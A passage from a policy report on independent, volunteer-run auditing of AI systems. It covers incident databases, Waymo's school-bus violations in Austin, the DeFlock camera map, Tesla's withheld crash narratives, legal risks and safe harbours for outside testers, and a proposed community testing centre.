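Anyone using these entries to count incidents by year would find one in 2023 and another in 2024, although neither happened. The OECD labels the summaries as AI-generated and states that they do not represent its official views, but a chart made from the data would still contain the errors. Volunteers running a catalogue could avoid most such errors by checking each date against the original source and merging duplicate entries. They should also keep their corrections visible, much as Indymedia's American site kept hidden posts readable.

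### What followed the harm

Most reported incidents do not lead to repair. Xiao, Zou and colleagues, in *What Comes After Harm?*, examined 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC repository, a separate catalogue that volunteers maintain. They looked for four kinds of response, and one incident could have several:

| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Acknowledgement, such as a company statement or a protest | 54% |
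| Attribution of responsibility, such as an outside audit | 47% |
| Remedy | 25% |
| Reform | 20% |

The company or other body responsible issued a statement in 51 percent of incidents, which was the most common response. Only 7 percent of incidents led to a change in law or policy, compensation was mentioned in 6 percent, and 4 percent ended with the withdrawal of a product or feature.

These shares are rough. The repository relies mainly on public sources, so it misses private settlements and unannounced changes, and the true rate of repair could be higher. But it probably also contains too many famous cases, in which companies face more pressure to act, so the true rate could instead be lower. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, classified most of the incidents, and it agreed with human reviewers on 87 percent of the actions in a test sample. That is accurate enough to show that statements are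 far more common than remedies, but classification errors could make up much of a figure as small as 6 percent.

Projects that collect data for one specific purpose have sometimes achieved more. Dai, Raji and colleagues describe FairFare, which pools pay data from ride-hailing drivers. Its statistics helped drivers to organise and contributed directly to legislation. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, used a browser extension in 2020 and 2021 to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos and that people who did not speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly to the report but never said whether it had changed its algorithm as a result, so Mozilla could not tell how much difference the volunteers had made.

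## Recordings of AI systems in streets and public places

Recordings of machines in public are easier to verify than the transcripts and complaints that chatbot users send in. When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, there are witnesses, and its number plate can be traced to an owner. In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses recorded driverless taxis passing illegally about 25 times, and the videos showed that the company's repair had not fully worked. They could not show why the cars did it, or whether human drivers would have done better. The cameras also belonged to a school district that, unlike volunteer groups, has its own police. DeFlock, a volunteer map of number-plate cameras, is closer to the Indymedia model, but it records the locations of machines rather than their behaviour.

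### The Austin school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. On 22 September 2025, one of them drove around a school bus that was letting children off in Atlanta. A woman filmed it, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Car Illegally Passes Stopped School Bus in Atlanta*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists only this incident, which the agency had learned of from the media. The agency thought earlier incidents were very likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

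The Atlanta case prompted the Austin Independent School District to look through its own recordings. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that bus drivers had reported nothing. The buses' cameras had been recording violations since August, but nobody had checked the recordings for Waymo's cars.

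On 20 November the district's lawyers sent Waymo a letter (Austin ISD, 2025) listing 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets when children were travelling to and from school. Waymo disagreed about the risk and refused. Local officials had little power to force it to comply, because Texas has barred cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017.

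Five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that new software was in place. Some of the cars involved may still have had the old version, which weakens the evidence against the repair. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that the company installed the software gradually between 5 and 17 November, and the last of the 19 videos dates from 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

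The later videos are harder to dismiss. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* describes one from 1 December, in which a Waymo passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute. That month the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test, and an official told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the district had issued 25 tickets by March. About six of them therefore came after Waymo had updated every car, or roughly one every two weeks of term. The update seems to have reduced violations without ending them, although the number of Waymo cars near school buses may also have changed.

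Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, after updating them all. It said the new software made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the repair was adequate, in a review of 2,895 vehicles. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, puts this at nearly three-quarters of the cars Waymo owns. Most of the violations the agency had identified took place after the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). But the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the repair was complete, and the agency's first inquiry stayed open for almost a year afterwards. Most violations could therefore have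 occurred after the repair even if Waymo's cars were breaking the law much less often. Outsiders cannot check this, because the total number of incidents is not public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if a camera records the violation and the police act on it.

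### What a bus camera can prove

Each Austin video shows a car, its plate and the bus's signals. School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* explains that a contractor, BusPatrol, supplies the footage and that police confirm each violation before issuing a $300 citation. The police check matters because the scheme's revenue pays for the cameras. Citations go to the registered owner, which for these taxis is Waymo. Pickford told The Texas Tribune that Waymo had paid every ticket on time, and took this as proof that the company knew what its cars were doing.

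AI has made video easier to fake, but a faked school bus video would have to match the bus's route, witnesses' accounts and Waymo's own record of where its cars had been. Waymo could easily expose a mistake. A chat transcript, which anyone can edit, rarely has this much evidence to check it against.

The videos could not show the cause. Waymo says in its recall report that its cars are designed not to obstruct certain vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. After a software release in August, some cars stopped for a school bus but then drove on because the system classed them as obstructing the bus. Waymo linked only 12 citations to this fault, the earliest from 25 September, whereas the district's videos begin on 19 August. Some of the district's cases may therefore have had other causes.

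*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. A Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus, and its system prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. Anyone who saw only the video from the bus would probably have blamed the software.

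Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so it is unclear whether Waymo's cars were any worse than ordinary drivers. School Transportation News reports that about 8,000 drivers illegally passed Austin's school buses between mid-August and 10 February. Waymo's 25 tickets would be about 0.3 percent of that total, but the percentage means little without Waymo's share of the traffic near stopped buses. Waymo has its cars' mileage records, but the district does not. Pickford observed that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, while Waymo's cars kept illegally passing buses. Because the same software drives the whole fleet, Waymo should have treated a ticket to one car as a warning about all of them.

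### Public cameras and bystanders' phones

The district could count violations across all its routes because every school bus has cameras, whereas bystanders film only what they happen to see and find striking. The district also had lawyers, buses to lend and a formal role in the NTSB's investigation. The Atlanta woman's single video still helped start a federal inquiry and led the district to search recordings it already had. A volunteer group might achieve as much by asking other public bodies with cameras to search their own recordings.

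A video can prove that an incident happened but give a poor idea of how much it mattered. On 1 March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and a bystander's video spread widely. A police officer moved the car within two minutes of arriving, and emergency officials said the incident had not significantly hindered their response. The city's log, which lists 230 problems with driverless cars since 2023, is more useful for judging how typical such incidents are, though it too must miss cases that nobody reported.

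People with only a few recordings can also petition the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In September 2026 a petitioner alleged that Tesla's robotaxis broke the speed limit in school zones, and attached links to three videos. The agency opened a review of about 1,000 vehicles 16 days later to decide whether to grant the request (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). Three videos were enough to prompt the review, though they can't show how often the cars speed.

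### DeFlock

Flock Safety sells cameras, mainly to police forces, that photograph passing cars and read their number plates. Will Freeman created DeFlock, which maps these cameras and similar ones made by other companies. In a description quoted in beSpacific's *DeFlock An open-source project mapping license plate readers* (2026), DeFlock calls the cameras "AI-powered".

The locations go into OpenStreetMap, a world map that anyone can edit. *Flock Hunting*, by dabeaz, explains that a volunteer adds a camera by placing a point on the map, pasting in a few standard labels and setting the direction the camera faces. Nobody has to approve the entry first, so checking depends largely on other mappers, much as it did on Indymedia's newswire. In May 2026, a Californian volunteer asked for help in *Flock Cameras and Other ALPRS* (Ralphia, 2026) because some cameras were not Flock's and had no obvious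 maker. Another mapper suggested DeFlock's app and a chat channel on surveillance. Entries can be wrong or out of date, but anyone who doubts one can check it by visiting the location.

The map showed about 1,700 cameras in the United States in 2024 and, according to The Washington Informer, more than 117,000 this summer. *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026), published by a separate campaign site called DeFlock The USA, examined a researcher's data in September and found 123,638 Flock cameras in service, close to the company's public figure. It also rejected a higher count because that count included devices Flock had never built. The volunteers' total includes other makers' cameras, so they have probably missed at least several thousand of Flock's.

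404 Media, a technology news site, reported that Flock's website listed a total of 677 cameras for Colton, California, and that Freeman was using such figures to show volunteers where to search. The volunteers added the cameras' exact positions and directions. In Huntsville, Alabama, the map showed a ring of cameras around the city centre, all pointing outward. Freeman told Criminal Legal News that this suggested police cared more about who entered the area than who left. That may be right, but the map can't show why police chose those positions, how often the cameras misread a plate, or what officers search for.

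Flock's lawyers wrote to Freeman on 30 January 2025. 404 Media's *Flock Threatens Open Source Developer Mapping Its Surveillance Cameras* reports that they demanded he stop using the name DeFlock, which the company said diluted its trademark. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the digital rights group that had earlier helped Indymedia, took Freeman's case. EFF replied on 14 February that the claims were "groundless" and that Freeman would not comply (EFF, 2025). He kept the name, and the map has grown about sevenfold since. Freeman later told EFF that he had been "totally unprepared" for the letter, and without free lawyers he might have given in.

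By 22 October 2026, 284 local governments had cancelled contracts for number-plate cameras, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), a legal non-profit that is suing over the use of the cameras. The map may have helped residents to object, but nobody has measured its effect.

### Crash reports with the story removed

American carmakers have to tell NHTSA about certain crashes involving automated driving, including driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake but need a human to supervise them. A carmaker must report a crash involving driver assistance if the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and the crash either hurt or killed somebody or left a vehicle needing a tow.

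Companies may ask the agency to keep three parts of a report confidential: the software version, whether the system was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened (Consumer Reports, 2026). Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely be secret.

Tesla files about 85 percent of the driver-assistance reports and withholds 99.9 percent of its narratives, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars, has been working around this by matching Tesla's reports with local news. The city, month, vehicle, road and speed remain visible, along with the time of the crash. Journalists convert the time to the local zone, compare it with the police account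 and check that no other crash that month fits. They had identified nine fatal crashes by 15 October, including these three:

| Place | What the public had heard | What Tesla's report added |
|---|---|---|
| Lake Mary, Florida | A Tesla stood in a motorway lane for no known reason, and a lorry hit it | Driver assistance on, 0 mph |
| Moraine, Ohio | A "sedan" killed a motorcyclist | The car was a Tesla, with driver assistance on |
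| Buena Vista Township, New Jersey | A Tesla failed to stop and killed another driver | Driver assistance on, 4 mph |

Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three further matches in November. Volunteers could copy this method, since it needs only public documents and patience. A match shows that the system was on, but not that it caused the crash. The method works best for deaths that the local press covered.

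Secrecy can hide evidence that favours a company. In May 2026 Tesla released the narratives of 17 crashes involving its robotaxis, which it had also withheld. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* concluded that most were not the fault of Tesla's system. Several of the cars were standing still when somebody hit them. In two other crashes, a remote operator had taken control and driven the car into a fence or a barricade. A bystander filming either crash could not have known that a person was driving.

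The reporting rules also leave gaps that bystanders may fill. They cover crashes, so they did not require Waymo to report cars that passed school buses without hitting anyone. A carmaker's duty to report begins only when it learns of a crash. Consumer Reports cites an NTSB investigation which found that Ford learned from a social media post that a car using its driver-assistance system had been in a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks earlier.

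## Legal risks and protections for outside testers

Testing a chatbot, unlike filming a driverless car in the street, usually means opening an account and accepting terms that give the company a reason to ban the tester and sometimes grounds to sue. In the United States, a volunteer who asks a chatbot ordinary questions and publishes the answers is unlikely to be prosecuted. The more likely risks are losing the account, facing a lawsuit the group cannot afford to defend, and accidentally generating illegal images. Existing protections mostly help security researchers, academics and employees. Anonymous volunteers, the testers most like Indymedia's contributors, have the fewest protections.

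### What covers a developer's own tests

A developer can test its own model without permission because it owns the system. It can also bind its staff to confidentiality and decide which results to publish. An embedded evaluator can get some of the same protection by contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests including a safe harbour in the agreement, a promise not to punish research done in good faith under stated conditions. The agreement would specify which activities are protected and when the protection ends. Without such a promise, evaluators may test less or soften their conclusions for fear of a lawsuit.

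| | Developer's staff | Embedded evaluator | Outsider with an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to test | Comes with ownership | Set out in the agreement | Whatever the public terms allow |
| Access | Secure | Lasts as long as the agreement | The company can close the account |
| Publication | The developer decides | The developer may redact | The tester decides, and the company may sue |

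The freedom to publish in the last column is the main legal advantage of a counter-audit, but it can be expensive. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors have far less money than developers and might fear a lawsuit if an honest report lowered a company's share price. Auditors may then reasonably refuse to examine the riskiest systems, which most need examining. Brundage and colleagues are discussing professional firms, and a volunteer group would have even less money for lawyers.

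### Terms of service and closed accounts

A company's usage policy lists what people may and may not do with its AI. Breaking that policy also breaks the terms of service, the legal rules that every user accepts, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. All five companies prohibited "platform abuse", which often included getting round a model's safeguards or evading a ban. The paper concludes that the terms would forbid independent research into how easily safeguards fail, whatever the researcher's motive.

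Some of the rules also affect milder tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek restricted impersonation, and Google restricted fake personas that mislead others. These rules could cause trouble for a tester who poses as a teenager. OpenAI had to review and approve any use of its services for national security purposes, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for requesting approval. Google's rules were spread across several documents. A dispute with xAI would go to Texas and one with DeepSeek to Hangzhou, so a volunteer elsewhere might have to hire a lawyer abroad.

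Companies sometimes ban people who publish embarrassing results, which they can do at almost no expense and without going to court. In late 2023 the film artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills. Midjourney closed his account, then closed another after he signed up again and published more examples.

The threat can also distort the evidence. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) studied whether health chatbots treat patients differently. They created imaginary patients who differed in location, browsing history, beliefs and social circumstances, and turned questionnaires about vaccines and reproduction into long conversations. Terms of service, question limits and bot detection restricted large-scale testing through the ordinary website.

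Researchers can avoid some of these obstacles by using a developer's API, a paid connection that lets other software send questions to a model. But the API may leave out the consumer product's memory, location signals and safety filters. Gorijavolu and colleagues warn that a study done this way could miss the behaviour researchers were looking for. The developer could then fairly reply that the researchers had not tested the product people use, even though the developer's own rules had discouraged them from doing so.

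### Computer-misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, makes it a crime to use a computer without authorisation or to exceed one's authorised access. For years researchers worried that breaking a website's terms could therefore be a crime. Two computer scientists who wanted to use fake job applicants and fake employers to test hiring websites for discrimination asked a court to decide whether it was. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a website's terms was not a crime under the act. Other judges do not have to follow the decision because it came from a trial court.

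The Supreme Court narrowed the law nationwide a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was entitled to use for work. The court held that this did not violate the act, which applies to people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not to people who use parts open to them for a bad reason. A footnote left undecided whether a written rule can put something off limits or only a technical barrier, such as a password, can.

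Lower courts have filled some of the gap. In a dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, a federal appeals court found in 2022 that copying pages open to everyone probably does not break the act. This helps groups like Swarmchasers, who look for AI agents' messages on public websites. But hiQ later lost on the contract claim, partly because people working for it had used fake accounts. In an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the court ruled against a company that kept accessing Facebook after Facebook had formally demanded that it stop and blocked its internet address. A tester who opens a new account after a ban is therefore in a much weaker legal position than one who has only broken a rule.

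The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer bring charges under the act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The policy is useful, but prosecutors could withdraw it, and it does not stop a company from suing. It also concerns security flaws, and a serious fault such as a chatbot giving women worse career advice may not count as one.

### The copyright exemption

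A separate American law forbids people to bypass digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years on the advice of the Copyright Office. In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models, and the Librarian refused. The Copyright Office accepted that the research was important, but thought the obstacles came mainly from companies' control over accounts, not from the law on digital locks.

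The refusal of the exemption probably has a limited effect on volunteer testers. Typing a question into a chatbot does not bypass any technical protection, so most of the tests that volunteers can do never needed the exemption. The law is less certain for people who use technical methods to defeat a model's safeguards or extract hidden software. Exemptions last three years, so the next decisions are due in late 2027. Even if an exemption is granted then, a company could still close a tester's account.

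### Lawsuits over published findings

The leading case involves the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the British non-profit that later counted Grok's sexualised images. X sued CCDH in 2023 after it reported that hate speech and misinformation were spreading on the platform. According to EFF, the claims included breach of contract and violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. X objected that CCDH had used automated software to collect posts (scraping), which X's terms prohibited. It sought compensation for the advertisers it had lost.

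In March 2024, Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate Ltd* (2024), concluding that X was trying to punish its critics for their speech. A company can in principle recover the costs of a breach of contract, such as the expense of dealing with scraping, but X sought to recover losses from advertisers leaving over what the Center had published. The Knight First Amendment Institute, along with EFF and others, had argued that a company should not be able to use a contract claim to recover losses that come only from criticism.

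X appealed. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one appeal judge questioned the claim for contract damages and another doubted that anyone could be liable for publishing true information. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. If the judges uphold the dismissal, outside testers will have a strong precedent against this kind of suit in the western states the court covers. Scraping could still be unlawful under some contracts, and CCDH would still have spent three years defending itself.

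A critic who wins in court in one country may still have to defend a lawsuit in another. The American watchdog Media Matters reported in 2023 that advertisements on X had appeared beside pro-Nazi posts. X accused it of setting up accounts to produce that result, much as developers accuse testers of provoking failures. X sued Media Matters in Texas, and also in Ireland over an article it called defamatory. A California judge ordered X to stop the Irish case, but an appeals court cancelled the order because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it, according to *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules* (Varona, 2025). Media Matters had already cut staff in 2024, citing multiple legal attacks.

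Defamation is a greater danger in Ireland and England than in the United States, where a large company generally has to prove that a damaging statement about it was false, and often that the publisher knew this or was reckless. In Ireland and England, the publisher has to prove that the statement was true. Accurate attribution therefore matters legally as well as scientifically. "Agents running on Tencent's cloud tried to copy map data" is much easier to defend than "Tencent tried to copy map data". Dated transcripts and a published method help a group show that its claim is true, and asking the company for comment helps show that the group acted fairly.

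Many legal threats, like the letter to DeFlock's founder, never reach a court. Nobody knows how many findings have stayed unpublished because of such letters, and the number cannot be worked out from court records.

### Personal data

Volunteers who collect chat transcripts or scraped posts take on data-protection duties. European law exempts purely personal or household activity, but the exemption doesn't cover publishing people's data to the world. The European Union's highest court decided this in 2003 in the case of Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer whose home page gave details about fellow parish workers, including one woman's foot injury. A group that posts users' conversations online also falls outside the exemption, and those conversations may contain far more sensitive details about health, sex or politics.

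A 2019 ruling by the same court is more encouraging. It concerned Sergejs Buivids, who filmed police officers inside a Latvian police station and put the video on YouTube. The court ruled that data-protection law applied to the video, but that a person who is not a professional journalist can still benefit from the special rules for journalism if the purpose of publishing is to inform the public. Indymedia's volunteers could have made this argument, and AI testers can too, although each country sets its own exemptions and a court would still weigh the privacy of the people shown.

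The safest course is for testers to collect little data. A group that removes names and deletes what it does not need has less to protect and less for the police to take. Indymedia's volunteers learned this when the FBI obtained their servers.

### Illegal images

In many countries, computer-generated sexual images of children are illegal even if they show no real child. A tester who checks whether an image generator will produce them could therefore commit a crime, and good intentions may be no defence. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn that merely possessing the evidence, or sending it to the company as proof, may break the law.

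Researchers compared 12 channels for reporting faults in AI systems and found that few gave any guidance on child abuse material. In their comparison table, only the AI Incident Database does. Google's programme for security researchers sends people to a separate form for illegal content. The researchers' own reporting tool asks at the start whether a report involves child abuse material. If it does, the tool directs the user to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report.

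Developers face the same criminal law, even when they test their own models. In November 2025 the British government announced legislation to let authorised testers, including AI developers and child-protection charities, check whether models can produce these images. This is a sensible way to allow the work without giving criminals an excuse, but it does not protect volunteers without authorisation. Anyone who downloads a large random sample from a product like Grok may also receive some of these images without looking for them. Volunteers should leave both this testing and large random sampling to authorised bodies.

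### Visa bans

Foreign researchers now also have to consider American immigration policy. On 23 December 2025, the United States announced visa bans on five Europeans who had campaigned against online hate and disinformation or helped to write European rules. Common Dreams names them as Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH; Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner; Clare Melford, who heads the Global Disinformation Index; and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of the German group HateAid.

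Ahmed was reportedly the only one in the country, where he lives with his wife and daughter, both American citizens. Two days after the announcement, a judge blocked the government from detaining him. He suggested that he was a target because groups like his were pressuring AI and social media companies.

The policy behind the bans was broader than those five cases. It allowed officials to refuse or cancel visas, and to detain or deport foreigners, because of their work as researchers, campaigners, fact-checkers or online safety staff. A federal judge, James Boasberg, suspended the policy in July 2026 while a lawsuit continues, according to the Global Disinformation Index's *A milestone for GDI's free speech* (2026). The government could still win the case, so this protection may not last. Foreign testers living in the United States have the most to lose, because citizens cannot be deported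 for publishing the same findings.

### Safe harbours from companies

In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and campaigners signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, meaning a promise neither to sue good-faith testers nor to close their accounts. Protection from lawsuits alone is of little use to testers who can no longer access the product. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, noted that Congress had encouraged protections for security researchers but not yet for AI safety researchers.

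Almost two years later, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties, published the nearest thing to an industry standard, a framework under which an organisation promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorised. The organisation agrees not to take legal action, grants limited exemptions from its terms and supports researchers if somebody else pursues them over authorised work.

The framework binds only organisations that adopt it, and HackerOne offers it to its own customers. It also covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If a bank adopted it and a tester examined the bank's chatbot, which was built on another company's model, the bank would have promised to support the tester, but the model's developer could still close the tester's account or bring its own claim.

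The meaning of "good faith" can also cause problems. HackerOne reasonably excludes research done for extortion, and it advises researchers to ask first if their plans are borderline. That advice suits a counter-auditor less well than someone looking for a security hole the company wants to close, because asking can warn the company that a test is coming.

Companies also handle reports of security flaws and social harms differently. OpenAI encourages good-faith hackers to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws". Longpre and colleagues found that the bounty forms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were for vulnerabilities, while OpenAI had a separate form for harmful content. A volunteer who finds that a chatbot gives poorer answers in Hindi may not know which form to use, or whether any promise of protection applies.

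Most such programmes expect coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the company first and publishes after an agreed time. This is right for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but with evidence of discrimination the delay mainly gives the company time to prepare a reply, and a group should not agree to one with no end date. Nine of the 12 channels that Longpre and colleagues studied allowed some form of public disclosure.

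### Why developers restrict testing

Developers have real reasons for their rules. A criminal who wants instructions for a weapon can claim to be a researcher, and the developer has no easy way to check. Someone testing for leaks of personal data may obtain other people's data. A rival can also train a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation, and the rival's thousands of automated questions look much like an auditor's.

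These reasons justify some restrictions better than others. A paired test of two career questions might need about 2,000 answers, far fewer than a rival would normally want for copying a model, so a developer could give registered testers a generous quota at little risk. The danger of misuse justifies keeping a working method of defeating safeguards private until the company has fixed the weakness, but not banning somebody for showing that a chatbot gets election dates wrong.

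Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction about disclosure in general in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested. They think that people can discuss the broad risks of AI models openly without harming security, but that those able to fix a specific weakness should hear about it first. They also favour safe harbours for outside testers, arguing that thousands of people are willing to test AI systems, far more than any company employs, and that their varied backgrounds help them notice what a developer's staff would miss.

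Brundage and colleagues also support conditional safe harbours. Testers would have to follow good practice, avoid misusing sensitive information and obey other laws, and in a dispute they would have to show that they had done so. The protection should cover account bans as well as lawsuits. But the developer, the auditor or both should remain responsible for harm that the audit was supposed to catch. Companies could make most of these promises without waiting for legislation.

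Legislators have not yet required AI companies to offer outside researchers a safe harbour. California's SB 53, enacted three months after Bommasani and colleagues published their report, does not contain one. Davidson and colleagues propose that every company add a standard clause to its terms permitting genuine research with ethical oversight. This would help universities, which have ethics committees, but probably not volunteers, who usually lack them.

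### Data access in the European Union

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives some outside researchers a right to data from large online platforms and search engines. It covers services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has formally designated them. Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted can obtain non-public data if they need it to study serious risks to society. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. Other researchers, including those at non-profits, can get access to data that is already public on the platform. They do not need to belong to a research organisation, but they must meet the other conditions.

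The Commission enforced this in December 2025, when it fined X 120 million euros, partly for failing to give researchers proper access to public data. X is a designated platform, so the law covers the images and replies that Grok posts there.

The law is harder to apply to a separate chatbot. Davidson and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that it remained unclear whether the law covers large language models at all. A chatbot's search feature fits most easily, because search engines are one of the law's two categories, but the law might still not cover conversations about health or loneliness. The right to public data would also reveal little about a chatbot, since almost all its conversations are private. Studying those would require vetted access, which volunteers cannot get.

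### Where the public can report

An outsider who finds a serious problem can take it to a regulator as well as to the company. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public, not only from developers. A biased chatbot or AI agents on a public wiki would probably not meet the law's narrow definition of such an incident.

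Under the EU's AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the act may complain to the national authority that supervises the market, even if they are not a victim. The authority must take complaints into account, but the act does not require it to investigate or answer publicly. This process suits complaints about AI products better than complaints about the general-purpose models behind them, because the Commission's AI Office supervises those models and the act gives a specific right to complain about them only to companies that build on them.

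Neither route protects the person who uses it. Whistleblower laws protect people who report, but only those with a working relationship to the company. SB 53 covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. European law is wider and includes contractors and job applicants. Bommasani and colleagues discuss extending such protection to contractors and other third parties, and note that this would make companies set up more reporting channels. A company can't fire an outside tester, but it can close their account or sue them, and whistleblower law doesn't prevent either.

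### Who qualifies

| Protection or channel | University researcher | Non-profit | Anonymous volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safe harbour | Yes, if the company has adopted one | Yes, on the same condition | Perhaps, but hard to rely on without a name |
| Non-public platform data in the EU | Yes, after vetting | Only if it counts as a research organisation | No |
| Public platform data in the EU | Yes | Yes, if independent and able to secure the data | No |
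| Incident report in California | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Complaint under the EU's AI Act | Yes | Yes | In principle |
| Whistleblower law | No | No | No |

University researchers have the most protection, along with their employer's lawyers and an ethics committee. They also have less freedom, since the university may stop a project that breaks a company's terms. Davidson and colleagues add that someone has to keep checking those terms, which change without a fixed schedule, and that a change during a funded project could disrupt it.

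A non-profit can use most of the same channels, and it can sign agreements, buy insurance and speak for people who do not want to be named. However, a non-profit is also easy to sue, and few small groups have the money and allies that CCDH had to defend itself against X.

Anonymity helps volunteers avoid retaliation, but it makes legal protection harder to claim. A safe harbour protects people who can show that they acted in good faith, and a volunteer who has to prove this will usually have to say who they are. A court may also order a website or internet provider to identify an anonymous volunteer. Only three of the 12 reporting channels that Longpre and colleagues compared accept anonymous reports: Anthropic's, the AI Incident Database's and that of CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the repair of software flaws. The researchers' own tool lets people write and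 download a report without giving a name or leaving a copy on a server.

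## How a community-run testing centre could be organised

Volunteers who test AI systems on their own have little legal protection, so many would be safer working through an organisation that can sign agreements and answer lawyers' letters. A testing centre could keep Indymedia's self-governing local groups and let anyone file a report, but it would need stricter rules for accusations. It would mark each report as unverified until other people had reproduced the problem. Most of the tools for this work already exist. It would be harder to decide when to tell a company about a fault, check whether repairs worked, and find money that doesn't come from the companies under test.

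Nobody appears to have published a plan for a centre of this kind. The design proposed below combines existing projects, and the analogy with Indymedia is this report's own.

### From media centre to testing centre

| Part of an Independent Media Centre | Counterpart in a testing centre | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Open newswire | Public intake of reports | Every report carries an "unverified" label |
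| Features column | Verified findings | A second group must reproduce the result, so an editor's approval is not enough |
| Shared website software | Shared questions, marking rules and test scripts | Each script needs a version number, so that groups can compare results |
| Local collectives | Groups by language, trade or place | Each group signs its own results |
| Volunteer translators | Native speakers who check questions and answers | A translated question must ask the same thing as the original |

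Software for collecting users' reports is already available. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) describes a free browser extension that runs beside ChatGPT. Users fill in five fields: what happened, what they were trying to do, how it went, a satisfaction score and a link to the conversation. The system then fetches the text from ChatGPT's own sharing page, so the text is harder to doctor than a pasted transcript. Users need no account and can delete their reports at any time.

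In a two-week trial, 26 students filed 206 reports on their ChatGPT conversations. Twelve were unusable because the links had stopped working, so a centre should save a copy as soon as a report arrives and delete it if the user asks. The students rated the conversations 4.19 out of 5 on average, yet they did not get what they wanted in 23.1 percent of them. A centre that collected only star ratings would have missed many of those failures. But the students chose which conversations to report, so this is not ChatGPT's general failure rate.

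A testing centre could share its test scripts through Weval, which the Collective Intelligence Project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* describes as a public website where groups can post questions and marking rules for others to reuse. The project's *Democracy and AI* reports that a group called SimPPL used Weval to test AI answers about reproductive and maternal health in three Indian languages, with questions that 20 medical professionals had reviewed.

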